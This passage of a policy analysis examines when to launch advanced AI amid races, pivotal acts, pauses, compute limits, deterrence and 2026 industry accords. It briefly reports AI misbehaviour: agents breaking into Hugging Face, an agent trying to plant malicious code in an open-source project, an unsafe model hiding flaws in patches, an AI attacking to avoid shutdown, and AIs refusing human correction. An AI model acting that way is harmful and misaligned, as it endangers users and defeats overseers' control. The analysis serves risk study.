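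Individuals also disagree about the date. Bostrom notes that old, sick or poor people have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, so their best date is earlier than that of the young and comfortable. The February 2026 commentary that raised the possibility of outcomes worse than extinction points out that many Western politicians are old, which may give them a personal reason to hurry.

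Bostrom also describes the opposite failure, in which the people in charge keep postponing the launch. He compares them to a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water each time. Competition would probably keep them from delaying forever. He worries more about cases where one developer or international body controls the timing, so removing the race would not guarantee a well-timed launch.

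### Mistakes that push the date forward

A team in a race may also be wrong about the inputs. It knows how much care went into its own candidate but knows its rivals mostly through rumours and accidents, so it may underestimate its own transition risk and overestimate the hazard, and these errors compound. Suppose the true starting risk is 40% and the true hazard is 1% a month.

| What the team believes | Wait it chooses | Actual chance of success |
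|---|---|---|
| The truth | 15 months | 78% |
| Its own risk is half what it really is | 8 months | 76% |
| The hazard is twice what it really is | 9 months | 76% |
| Both of these | 2 months | 65% |

Either mistake alone does little damage, because the chance of success changes slowly near the best launch date. Together they lead the team to launch after two months, when it believes the risk is 17% but the actual risk is 33%. A reviewer who checks each estimate separately might find it only moderately optimistic or pessimistic, and miss how far the two together have moved the date.

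Teams can also create a high hazard by believing that one exists, because the belief leads them to launch earlier. Suppose two teams have candidates like the one above, and third parties add a hazard of 1% a month. If each team trusts the other to wait, both see a hazard of 1% and plan to launch together in month 15. Their chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 71%, which is lower than for one candidate because both must be safe. But if each thinks the other has a 6% monthly chance of launching an unsafe system, both see a total hazard of 7% and, under the rule, launch immediately. If their systems fail independently, the chance that both are safe is then 36%.

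The teams use the same rule with the same candidates in both cases, and only their expectations of each other differ. A public warning can start the process, because if a developer announces that its rivals are about to launch, those rivals have a reason to expect it to launch early. Bostrom lists the related danger that a campaign for a pause may draw attention to AI's strategic importance and intensify competition between states.

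Private reassurances would not help much, since a team planning to launch early would offer the same ones. Evidence from evaluators already working inside two companies would help more. They could confirm to each company that the other's candidate was still off and still being checked, without revealing how capable it was. If this lowered the monthly hazard each team attributed to the other from 6% to 1%, the total hazard would be 2% a month, and both teams would find it worth waiting almost nine months.

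## Whether activating a safe system ends the danger

Binder's rule for the launch date assumes that the hazard disappears once a safe system is running, and the advice to launch ahead of someone worse makes much the same assumption. But a rival could still launch an unsafe system the next day. The safe system helps against that danger only if it can stop the rival or limit the damage enough for people to survive.

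### The pivotal act

Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that building a safe AI is not enough, and that its builders must also use it for a *pivotal act*, something that keeps everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term more broadly as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Its examples include preventing all hostile superintelligences, perhaps only temporarily, and copying fifty researchers' minds into computers and running them 10,000 times faster, which would give each of them about 190 years of thinking time a week. Curing cancer doesn't count, because it would leave the danger from AI unchanged.

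Arbital compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck in which red aces are good superintelligences and black aces are bad ones. A pivotal act stops the deal or greatly improves the remaining cards. Raising the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be very desirable but not pivotal. In Scher's urn, by contrast, no draw prevents the next one.

Yudkowsky argues that computer chips are everywhere and methods keep improving, so two years after one developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to. If all the large developers hold back, they only postpone the day when a smaller one can do it. In his view, a system weak enough to be safe can't stop any of them, and one strong enough to stop them could also kill everyone. He concludes that "There are no pivotal weak acts," in a passage that Critch quotes and partly accepts in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022).

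His usual example is an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He doesn't recommend this and offers it as a mild overestimate of the power required. He sets a low bar for safety, and would accept a system that could do something on this scale with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

If he is right, the hazard stays as high as ever until the act succeeds, then drops close to zero. A team also can't shorten the waiting window by launching a weaker system that is easier to check.

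That last conclusion depends on how high the hazard is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong system has a 40% transition risk and removes the whole hazard, while a weaker one has a 10% risk and removes half. Suppose also that the danger ends after three years for some other reason. Launching the strong system today gives a 60% chance of avoiding a catastrophe. Launching the weaker one gives a 75% chance if the hazard is 1% a month, 59% if it is 2.3%, and 37% if it is 5%. Yudkowsky expects dangerous developers to multiply quickly, so he has reason to want the strong system. Someone who expects a low hazard should prefer the weaker one.

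Critch objects that the plan increases the danger. If a company plans to destroy everyone else's chips, its rivals will fear that it is about to wreck the world by mistake and will hurry to act first. The company would also have to hire people willing to break laws and cross borders, and its chief executive might wonder when one of them would steal a copy of the AI.

Critch would rather have many companies and states each make part of the change, in what he calls a *pivotal process*. In his example, they make the internet far more secure and build a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable any hardware that seems to be running a rogue AI. Yudkowsky replied that this sounds less frightening than burning GPUs only because it is vague about who controls the devices and what happens to countries that refuse them. Another reader doubted that anyone could build a detector clever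 enough to recognise a rogue AI but too simple for one to hack. Critch thinks such a process is safer and more practical to attempt, but he doesn't predict that it will succeed.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Pivotal acts means something specific* thinks the idea of pivotal acts replaces a messy problem with a tidy but harder one, and challenges readers to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years.

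### Magma, IAIA and three phases

Karnofsky expects the danger to end more slowly. In a 2022 scenario, he imagines a company, Magma, that could build *transformative* AI within a year, meaning AI that could enormously speed up science and technology. Magma has six months to two years before there is much chance of anyone else deploying something similar, a longer lead than the few months developers seem to have today. An international agency, IAIA, tracks AI projects and tries to stop dangerous ones. Karnofsky assumes that Magma and IAIA are well-intentioned and trust each other, which he admits is relatively rosy.

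In phase 1, nobody has a system that is both transformative and safe. Magma works mainly on making its own system safe. It also guards the weights, publishes evidence about the danger, and looks for deals with competitors, even mergers, that would reduce the pressure to race. IAIA monitors developers and presses the careless ones to improve. Both share information selectively, because a result that helps a careful developer make its AI safer may also help a careless one make its AI more powerful.

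Phase 2 begins when Magma has a powerful system it can be confident is safe, but other developers may still launch dangerous ones. Magma then deploys its system widely. Some copies find and repair security holes that a dangerous AI could exploit, or watch for signs of such an AI. Others do safety research that Magma can share. Even ordinary commercial work helps a little, because a dangerous AI competing with safe ones would have more trouble earning money or finding allies. IAIA can use the same systems to check whether developers are keeping their agreements.

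Magma also has to keep building more capable systems, or dangerous systems will overtake its own. Each new system needs its own checks and has its own waiting period. Karnofsky therefore dislikes talk of "solving" the alignment problem, which suggests that one success would cover every later system.

Phase 3 begins when there is very little risk of anyone deploying a misaligned AI. People may still misuse AI, for example to seize power, but the danger that made Magma hurry is mostly gone.

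The risk that somebody launches an unsafe system therefore continues after a safe one is activated. If that risk is 2.3% a month when Magma activates its system, and Magma's work halves it every six months, there is still an 18% chance that somebody eventually launches an unsafe system. If each halving takes two years, the chance is 55%.

If the hazard would otherwise stay constant, each month that Magma waits delays the whole decline by a month. The best launch date is therefore the same as in Binder's model, even if the decline is slow.

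Karnofsky lists several ways phase 2 could fail. Safety methods might stop working on more advanced systems, or careless developers might put in more resources and pull ahead. Dangerous AIs might also do catastrophic damage even if safe ones had several times as many resources. In any of these cases, he would look to governments to suppress dangerous projects.

He can imagine Magma and IAIA supporting, as a last resort, the launch of a system that carries a real risk of catastrophe if somebody else is about to launch a worse one. He wants a high bar for this decision, since any developer may be biased towards thinking the world is better off if it goes first.

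### No decisive launch

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that so much could depend on one launch. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as a normal technology, like electricity or the internet. They think the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent, and they don't expect AI to improve so suddenly that institutions have no time to adapt.

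"AI as Normal Technology" argues that inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to use it each take time, especially where mistakes are costly. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tests were far too easy because one of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

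Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour *resilience*, which means preparing society to absorb harm and recover from it, over drastic measures to control superintelligent AI. After the stock market's "flash crash" in 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced rules that halt trading when prices move too fast. If defences improve in this way as each new danger appears, there is no distinct waiting period. A developer would test each product for its intended use, but would have no reason to coordinate one long wait with its rivals or to launch early to save the world from them.

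The first dangerous AIs might also attack before they are strong enough to win. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* suggests that an AI expecting to be shut down might accept a small chance of success or misjudge the situation. People could then survive the attack and learn from it.

Recent figures on hacking give this view some support. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), organisations had catalogued roughly 95,000 new software flaws by November, but the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used had grown by only about 200. Finding flaws has apparently become much easier without a matching rise in known attacks. (Some attacks stay hidden, of course. One group of suspected spies used a flaw in VMware's software for more than two months before a fix came out.)

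But attackers can adopt a tool faster than a hospital can, because they don't have to satisfy a regulator or retrain a workforce. According to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026), Google's security researchers found that at least one criminal or hostile operation now uses AI to turn a newly released patch into a working attack without human help. Slow adoption may therefore hurt defenders more than attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI's risks come mainly from deployment, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

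### When attack is easier than defence

A safe system may work as intended and still fail to protect people. Suppose a network has 100 serious flaws, any one of which may be enough for an attack. The defenders' AI finds and repairs 95 of them, and an attacker's AI has a 50% chance of finding each flaw. If the two search independently, the attacker's AI has a 97% chance of finding at least one of the five remaining flaws.

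The defenders do much better if both AIs tend to find the same flaws. If the attacker can find only flaws that the defenders have already repaired, the attack fails. There is evidence of some overlap. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have seen several cases in which an AI tool found a flaw and another researcher later found it independently. They now plan to release fixes more often instead of saving them up, because an attacker may soon find a flaw that defenders have found but not repaired.

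In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) gives other reasons why good AIs might fail to contain bad ones. People may not trust the good AIs enough to let them act, and the good AIs may lack resources. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would be enough, and thinks the only feasible remedies may be extreme. One is to prevent anyone from creating bad AIs. Another is to rely on friendly AIs that don't let humans correct them, which would make any mistake in their goals permanent.

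If activation removes only part of the hazard, a team has less reason to hurry. Suppose a safe system removes a share g of the hazard, and the danger will end on some fixed date for other reasons. A month's delay then costs only the protection that the system would have given, because the rest of the hazard would be there anyway. The stopping rule becomes

r = gλ/(gλ + δ)

The table uses the same candidate as before, with a transition risk that starts at 40% and falls at a rate of 10% a month. The hazard is 2.3% a month, and the danger lasts three years.

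| Share of the hazard removed | Best wait | Transition risk at launch | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | The same chance if the team launches in month 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8 months | 19% | 68% | 68% |
| Half | 14 months | 10% | 51% | 49% |
| A fifth | 22 months | 4% | 45% | 41% |
| None | Never launch | – | 44% | 36% |

If the system removes only a fifth of the hazard, a team that launches in month 8 because it expects to end the danger does worse than one that never launches. Even launching on the best date is barely worth the risk, and if the system removed only a tenth of the hazard, launching would not be worth the risk at any time in the three years. The table counts only protection against other people's AIs, and a team might have other reasons to launch, such as Bostrom's hope of curing diseases.

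The team should therefore activate a safe system early if it would eventually remove the whole hazard, even if that would take years. If the system would leave most of the hazard in place however long it ran, the team should spend longer on its checks.

### Early access for defenders

Anthropic gave its partners in Project Glasswing access to Claude Mythos Preview before any general release, so that they could strengthen their defences first. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the initial partners. More than 40 other organisations got access. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic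 thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need such tools, so at most about one in a thousand of them had access.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which carries much of the internet's traffic, found 400 of these. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws of all kinds in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

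Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 flaws as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, checked 1,752 of them and judged 91% to be real and 62% to be high or critical. By then Anthropic had told the projects' maintainers about 530 serious flaws, of which they had fixed 75. OpenAI had already released a system that matched Mythos Preview on one simulated attack.

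Anthropic pointed out that it was still early in the 90 days that maintainers usually get before a flaw becomes public. But repairs didn't speed up. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports an analysis of Anthropic's public records as of 2 November by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. Of 37,966 possible flaws, Anthropic had listed 7,349 individually. Garrity counted 5,276 of those as real after removing duplicates and withdrawn reports, and only 217 had been marked as fixed. Since his previous analysis in September, Anthropic had listed 4,613 more flaws and marked only 15 more as fixed.

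The 217 understates the whole programme. In May, Anthropic described these records as covering its own scans of open-source code, so they leave out most of what partners repaired in their own products. Mozilla's 271 fixes alone exceed the total. Anthropic also thinks it misses some repairs that maintainers don't announce. Even so, 15 fixes in about two months is very few.

There are too few people to check reports and write repairs, and false reports take time away from real ones. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 by early November. He found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and confirmed six as real but of low severity.

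Companies that own their code have moved faster. Microsoft shipped more than 5,100 security fixes in the first eleven months of 2026, compared with an average of around 100 a month the year before, and Oracle now issues its main security updates monthly instead of quarterly, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026). Nobody has shown how many of these changes are due to Mythos Preview, since companies also use other AI tools.

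Mythos Preview's advantage over those tools is disputed. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) denies that it is better than other models at finding flaws and complains that Anthropic withholds the details outsiders need to judge this. AISI's simulations did show that the model was unusually good at long attacks, but finding flaws is a different skill. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that Anthropic released its partners from their original confidentiality terms in May, which at least let them publish more of the evidence.

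If Schneier is right, defenders lose little when such a system stays off, because they can do much of the work with models that are already public. Anthropic's own figures partly support this. In three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which was generally available, to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code. For a waiting team, the relevant g is the share of the hazard that its candidate would remove and existing systems could not.

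Repairs also have to reach users. Until they do, publishing a patch can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. A team that spends all of a six-month lead checking its candidate will not have used it to repair anything by the time outsiders catch up, and most users may then take months to install a fix. The team could use older, better-tested systems for repairs while the checks continue, or give a few defenders early access to the candidate.

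The second option has its own danger, because many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write patches as well as to find flaws. An unsafe candidate writing patches could hide new flaws in the software that everyone's defences depend on. In AISI's July tests, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public project and failed only because the maintainer refused it. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, already lets some customers install AI-written patches before its engineers finish reviewing them.

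## Restraining everyone else during the wait

Even an active safe system may leave much of the danger in place, so the waiting teams or their governments could also restrain other developers directly. Some measures reduce the number of developers able to launch an unsafe system, some make each one less likely to do so, and some delay when more developers gain the ability. The table applies these changes to the worked example, which begins with two capable outside teams.

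| Change to the worked example | Cumulative risk, 6-month wait | 12-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 40% |
| One of the first two outside teams drops out | 13% | 33% |
| New outside teams arrive half as often | 15% | 33% |
| Each outside team is half as likely to launch | 10% | 24% |
| No outside team can launch before month six | 2% | 19% |

Slowing the arrival of new teams helps little in a short wait, because the first two teams can launch from the start. Over a year, slowing arrivals helps as much as removing one of the first two. Delaying everyone works best but is the hardest to arrange, because it requires restraint from developers who never agreed to wait.

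### Joining the leader

A developer can reduce the number of possible launchers by giving up its own attempt. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. A typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

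A merger between two teams removes one competitor, and the merged teams no longer have to hurry to beat each other. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues gives some idea of the benefit. If enmity is at its maximum, μ is 1 and no team knows any team's capability, the risk of disaster is 67% with three teams and 50% with two.

OpenAI's Charter commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. This requires one developer to be clearly ahead, which may not be the case if several are only a few months apart. Several might have a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, and OpenAI might count itself among them. The Charter also names no outside judge of whether another project is close enough or careful enough. In late 2026 OpenAI was still competing with the other leading developers, so the commitment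 had not visibly changed the race.

A merger puts more power in fewer hands, which will concern anyone who shares Elithrion's worry about a god-emperor. It also removes an independent reviewer, because the staff who might have found the leader's mistakes now work for the leader. A developer could help without merging if it stopped training its own system, lent the leader computing power for the checks, and kept its reviewers separate. That would remove a competitor and might shorten the waiting window.

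### A pause that both sides keep

Rivals who won't join forces may still agree to pause. Bostrom thinks some pragmatic cooperation might be possible if American and Chinese projects are equally advanced when dangerous systems come within reach. To delay more capable systems, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors confirming that their biggest data centres are idle. Each side needs to be able to detect cheating early enough to respond.

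Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how long that is, starting with a leader that halts alone. The follower progresses through its own research and by picking up what the leader has discovered. As it closes the gap, it has less left to pick up, so it slows down. Let u be the ratio of borrowed progress to the follower's own research when the leader halts. If the follower's own research continues at a constant speed, and it had been keeping pace until then, a follower L months behind catches up after

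L × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u

months. A follower that learns nothing from the leader has a u of zero, and a six-month gap lasts six months. If u is 3.9, borrowing supplies about 80% of the follower's initial progress, and the same gap lasts twelve months. The lead time of a team that stopped could therefore be longer than the four to seven months by which open-weight systems trail closed ones. But nobody has measured u. Gan chose a value to match a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which a leader about six months ahead could halt for roughly a year.

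If both sides halt, the gap between them stays the same but their computing power keeps growing. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months, so a follower that starts cheating later catches up faster. It needs 12 months if it cheats from the start of the halt, 8.6 months if it starts after a year, and 5.7 months if it starts after two years. An alarm that takes ten months to go off would therefore come before the follower catches up only if the cheating began early in the halt, and would be too late if it began after a year.

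Gan then works out when both sides would keep their promise. In the example, each country gets 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1 if they race openly. A country that advances secretly gets 3.2 if the other doesn't respond. If the other side discovers the cheating in time, it resumes work and the open race begins. With a probability q of timely discovery, cheating is worth q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3.2 on average. That equals 2.5 when q is about 32%, so cheating is worth less than keeping the pause if the chance of discovery is higher.

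When the follower needs 12 months to catch up, it is enough for monitoring to uncover cheating after 31 months on average. As the catch-up time shrinks, monitoring has to uncover cheating sooner and costs more. In the example, the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months in month 18.9, and the necessary monitoring then costs more than the countries gain from pausing instead of racing. If both countries also do verified safety research, the agreement can last until month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement fails from the start.

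The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause between the United States and China, from 2035 to 2040, that would last far beyond any of these dates. Gan's figures suggest that monitoring would have to become cheaper or better during the pause, because an arrangement that is good enough in the first year may not be in the third. The figures don't show that the pause would fail, since Gan had no evidence for how much each country values survival and control.

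A 32% chance of discovery leaves a 68% chance that cheating goes undetected. The risk of discovery may deter a government that weighs the odds as Gan assumes, but it protects nobody if a government cheats anyway and its system is unsafe. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheats from the start of a three-year pause overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the final level of capability first after it resumes. Cheating may therefore not change which country wins, but an unsafe system from the country in second place can cause the same catastrophe.

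In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 29% if only the leader pauses for a year, and 27% if both do, so agreement adds little in the first year. But an agreement lets both countries keep pausing, and a two-year joint pause lowers the risk to 7%. All these figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. If the second country instead continues until it finishes too, the risk after a two-year joint pause is 79%, so a long pause is worth much less if the resulting systems can't protect anyone.

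### A ban in one country

A government can restrain developers who would never sign a voluntary agreement. If it knows who they are and enforces a moratorium, it can reduce the number of possible launchers within its borders to zero. In November 2026, US Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

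Bostrom lists many ways a pause like this could backfire. The work may continue elsewhere, in secret or under less scrupulous developers. Suppose four developers each have a hazard of 0.5% a month, or 2% together. If a ban stops all four, and their staff and customers move to a single careless developer abroad with a hazard of 3% a month, the ban has raised the risk. An exemption for national security could have a similar effect inside the country, because it would push the work into military projects with less public oversight and perhaps less competent safety research.

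Gan's model contains a milder version of the same problem. A rule that capped the leading country's risk each month would lower that country's chance of causing a catastrophe but raise the overall chance of one. The rule slows the leader most when its systems are very capable, which lets a rival with weaker safety research catch up at the most dangerous stage.

The hardware overhang that Bostrom fears could be large. On Gan's assumptions, a developer that resumes after two years has 16 times as much computing power. Because extra computing power brings diminishing returns, its research would run about four times as fast, so a year's progress could take three months. Any checks that relied on the old pace would have to run four times as fast too.

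Some of the other dangers on Bostrom's list are political. If a campaign for a pause fails and no catastrophe follows, people may ignore the next warning. A badly written law could keep staff busy with paperwork that has little to do with the real risk. A temporary ban might become permanent, though Bostrom thinks this is less likely if officials adopt it for practical reasons than if it comes from a political movement against AI.

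One answer is to allow development whenever a system meets a safety standard. Bostrom thinks this might be better in theory than an outright ban, but that legislators would struggle to write sensible criteria precisely enough. Reviewers under joint approval also have to decide what counts as safe, but they can change a faulty test faster than a legislature can change a law.

People who favour a halt make some of the same criticisms of a national one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, and that if China paused too but nobody restrained other countries, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Bostrom treats the chance of others catching up as a reason to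 be wary of pauses, whereas the paper concludes that the halt has to cover the whole world.

### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at MIRI, whose views have changed greatly since the 2013 scenario in which it builds the first powerful AI itself. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe, which could take decades. They argue that governments would not accept even a 10% chance of extinction from any other technology, and that researchers are not on course to make superintelligence safe in time.

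The draft would ban anyone from training a system with more than 10^24 calculations. Anyone who wants to use between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and have to accept monitoring. People could keep using existing systems, including some that exceed the upper limit, such as DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 calculations to train.

To enforce the limits, the coalition would find existing AI chips and track new ones. Investigators could use sales records, electricity consumption, inspections and whistleblowers' tips. Nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored site. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips at monitored sites to check whether the owners were running old systems or training new ones.

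Such a halt would delay the arrival of new launchers and reduce the number who could ever train a dangerous system. The coalition would pressure countries that stayed outside by restricting their access to chips and imposing sanctions. If those measures failed, members could disrupt a dangerous project by other means. The proposal therefore covers third parties, unlike most of the other measures.

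Scher and colleagues disagree with Bostrom mainly about timing. Bostrom would pause once developers have a powerful system to study. Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier because nobody can reliably predict how much training will produce a dangerous system, so waiting may mean stopping too late. They also argue that once such a system exists, governments need much more intrusive supervision, because they have to control everyone who could run it as well as everyone who could train another.

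The second reason also applies to the plan to build, check and wait, because somebody might steal a candidate from a disk and run it. If Scher and colleagues are right, the teams should agree to wait before they build their candidates, when there is nothing yet to launch by mistake. They would lose the chance to test the real system, which might slow their safety research.

Opponents of the draft can also object that governments would gain dangerous powers by tracking chips and researchers. Bostrom fears that the apparatus for enforcing a pause could lead towards totalitarianism, and that a worldwide ban could last for ever because no country would be left to resume the work. Scher and colleagues accept part of this criticism but think the present course is worse, since a company that built an obedient superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of it. They suggest narrow legal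 powers and shared international control as safeguards. Neither side has much evidence, because nobody has tried a halt of this kind.

The draft also leaves existing chips in place, so a country that withdrew could start a large training run fairly soon. If the coalition destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose the weaker version so that people could keep the benefits of current AI, and they rely on inspection and enforcement to compensate for its weakness. They admit that governments lack the will to adopt even this version, and propose reaching it in stages that start with openness and confidence-building.

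### Why a limit on computing power weakens

A fixed limit gets weaker as algorithmic efficiency grows. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that efficiency triples every year. The table shows how this would weaken their limits.

| Years after the limit takes effect | What the largest legal run is worth, in calculations at the starting efficiency | Limit needed to stay as strict | Cluster that matches 16 H100s at the start |
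|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 16 chips |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 5 chips |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2 chips |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^22 | A fifth of a chip |

After about four years, a run small enough to need no approval would match the largest one allowed at the start. The rule about clusters would fail sooner. If each H100 manages about 10^15 useful calculations a second, 16 of them would take two years to carry out 10^24. A group hiding such a cluster might not be willing to wait that long, but if it started two years later, it could get the same result in under three months.

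The steady decline is predictable, and Scher and colleagues worry more about sudden drops. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the calculations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A quite different method of building AI might need so little computing power that the limits would hardly matter.

One remedy is to keep lowering the limit as algorithms improve. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that could do this, modelled on the one that oversees nuclear energy. This works for a few years, but the last column of the table shows that inspectors would eventually have to watch ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

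They therefore want to restrict the research itself, though they agree that this is normally a bad idea. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), controlling only computing power would let progress continue through better data and algorithms. If restrictions halved the rate of improvement, so that efficiency tripled every two years instead of every year, it would take about five years instead of two and a half before one chip could do the work that 16 do now.

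Inspectors would have some advantages. Researchers need computing power to test new ideas, and Scher and colleagues think in their 2026 paper that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Officials could interview these people, protect whistleblowers and check that approved training runs use only known methods. But Scher and colleagues also think AI research will probably be automated, and an AI that does the work of a hundred researchers would leave inspectors with fewer people to question.

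The historical evidence is mixed on whether states could find a secret project. In the 1970s and 1980s, Western governments failed to uncover the scale of the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, and defectors later revealed much of it. A large data centre is easier to detect than a laboratory because it uses so much electricity. A secret algorithm can't be detected this way, though large-scale tests of it might be.

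### A rival who is about to launch

Suppose there is no agreement, and a government learns that a rival will probably be able to launch a powerful AI within two years. This is the *rival deployment problem*. The government can let the rival go ahead, agree terms with it beforehand, or try to stop it by force.

Letting the rival activate its AI avoids a war. States have accepted comparable threats before, as when the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from getting nuclear weapons. This can also be the safest choice. If the rival's candidate has a transition risk of 10% and the government's own has 20%, the world is better off if the government stands aside. OpenAI's assist clause is based on the same reasoning. But the government may not know either figure, and once it stands aside, nothing obliges the rival to finish its checks.

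An agreement made beforehand would have to cover both how safe the system must be and what its owner may do with it. Most states would agree that nobody should launch an uncontrollable AI, and medical research would be an easy use to allow. Other uses would be more contentious. Even preventing dangerous AIs, which a safety researcher might put first, could require surveillance that other states consider an attack on their sovereignty.

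Each side would also want proof that the other was keeping to the terms. The two sides might give advance notice of large training runs, or install locks that prevent either from starting one without the other's permission, much as some nuclear weapons need codes from two people. If the rival keeps its system off during negotiations, the talks lengthen the waiting window, so governments would do better to settle most of the terms before either side has a candidate.

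In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe the third option as a form of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, perhaps starting with covert cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, bombing data centres. The threat is meant to make each state less likely to attempt a launch, and carrying it out would delay a state that tried anyway.

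Sabotaging a rival gives a team more time but risks a war. Suppose the team would otherwise launch just before its rival, with a transition risk of 20%, and a safe launch would end the danger. Sabotage gives the team six more months, and each month its work removes a tenth of the remaining transition risk, which falls to 11%. If other developers add a 1% risk of catastrophe each month, the team's chance of success rises only from 80% to 84%. The attack is worthwhile only if the chance that it starts an equally catastrophic war is below 5%.

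Deterrence also works poorly during the wait. Bombing a data centre can stop a system from being trained, but a finished candidate is a file that its owner can copy and hide. A team that keeps a finished candidate switched off may look to foreign rivals as if it is preparing to take over, and they may attack it or rush their own systems. Reports from outside evaluators would help only if the rival government trusted them.

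The best defence of deterrence is that its threats may bring about an agreement, so nobody has to carry them out. Iran is a partial example. Sanctions helped persuade it to accept limits and inspections in 2015, after a cyberattack on its uranium centrifuges had delayed its nuclear programme. But the United States withdrew three years later, so an agreement reached under pressure may not last. Such threats would do little against a small group that has downloaded an open-weight system, because there may be no known data centre to attack.

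Agreeing terms early, backed by some threat of sanctions, looks like the best of these choices when there is time. If the rival is weeks from launching, only the other two may still be possible.

### What governments and companies had agreed by December 2026

Late in 2026, several of these ideas moved from research papers into politics. In September, Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the evaluators. The measures that would slow other developers require action by those developers or their governments.

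At the end of the month, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

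The companies agreed to deadlines at a meeting with officials on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by the end of the year, each was to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce how it would monitor its models' alignment and keep them from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards were due by 31 January 2027, when the companies also aimed to have independent board committees review their compliance.

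If the companies keep these promises, accidents like those of the summer should become less likely. The reported terms neither require a company to delay a launch nor allow one signatory to stop another. The accord also leaves out the Chinese developers of the open-weight systems that follow a few months behind. In the worked example, the accord might lower the accident rate of 0.3% a month but would not affect the outside teams.

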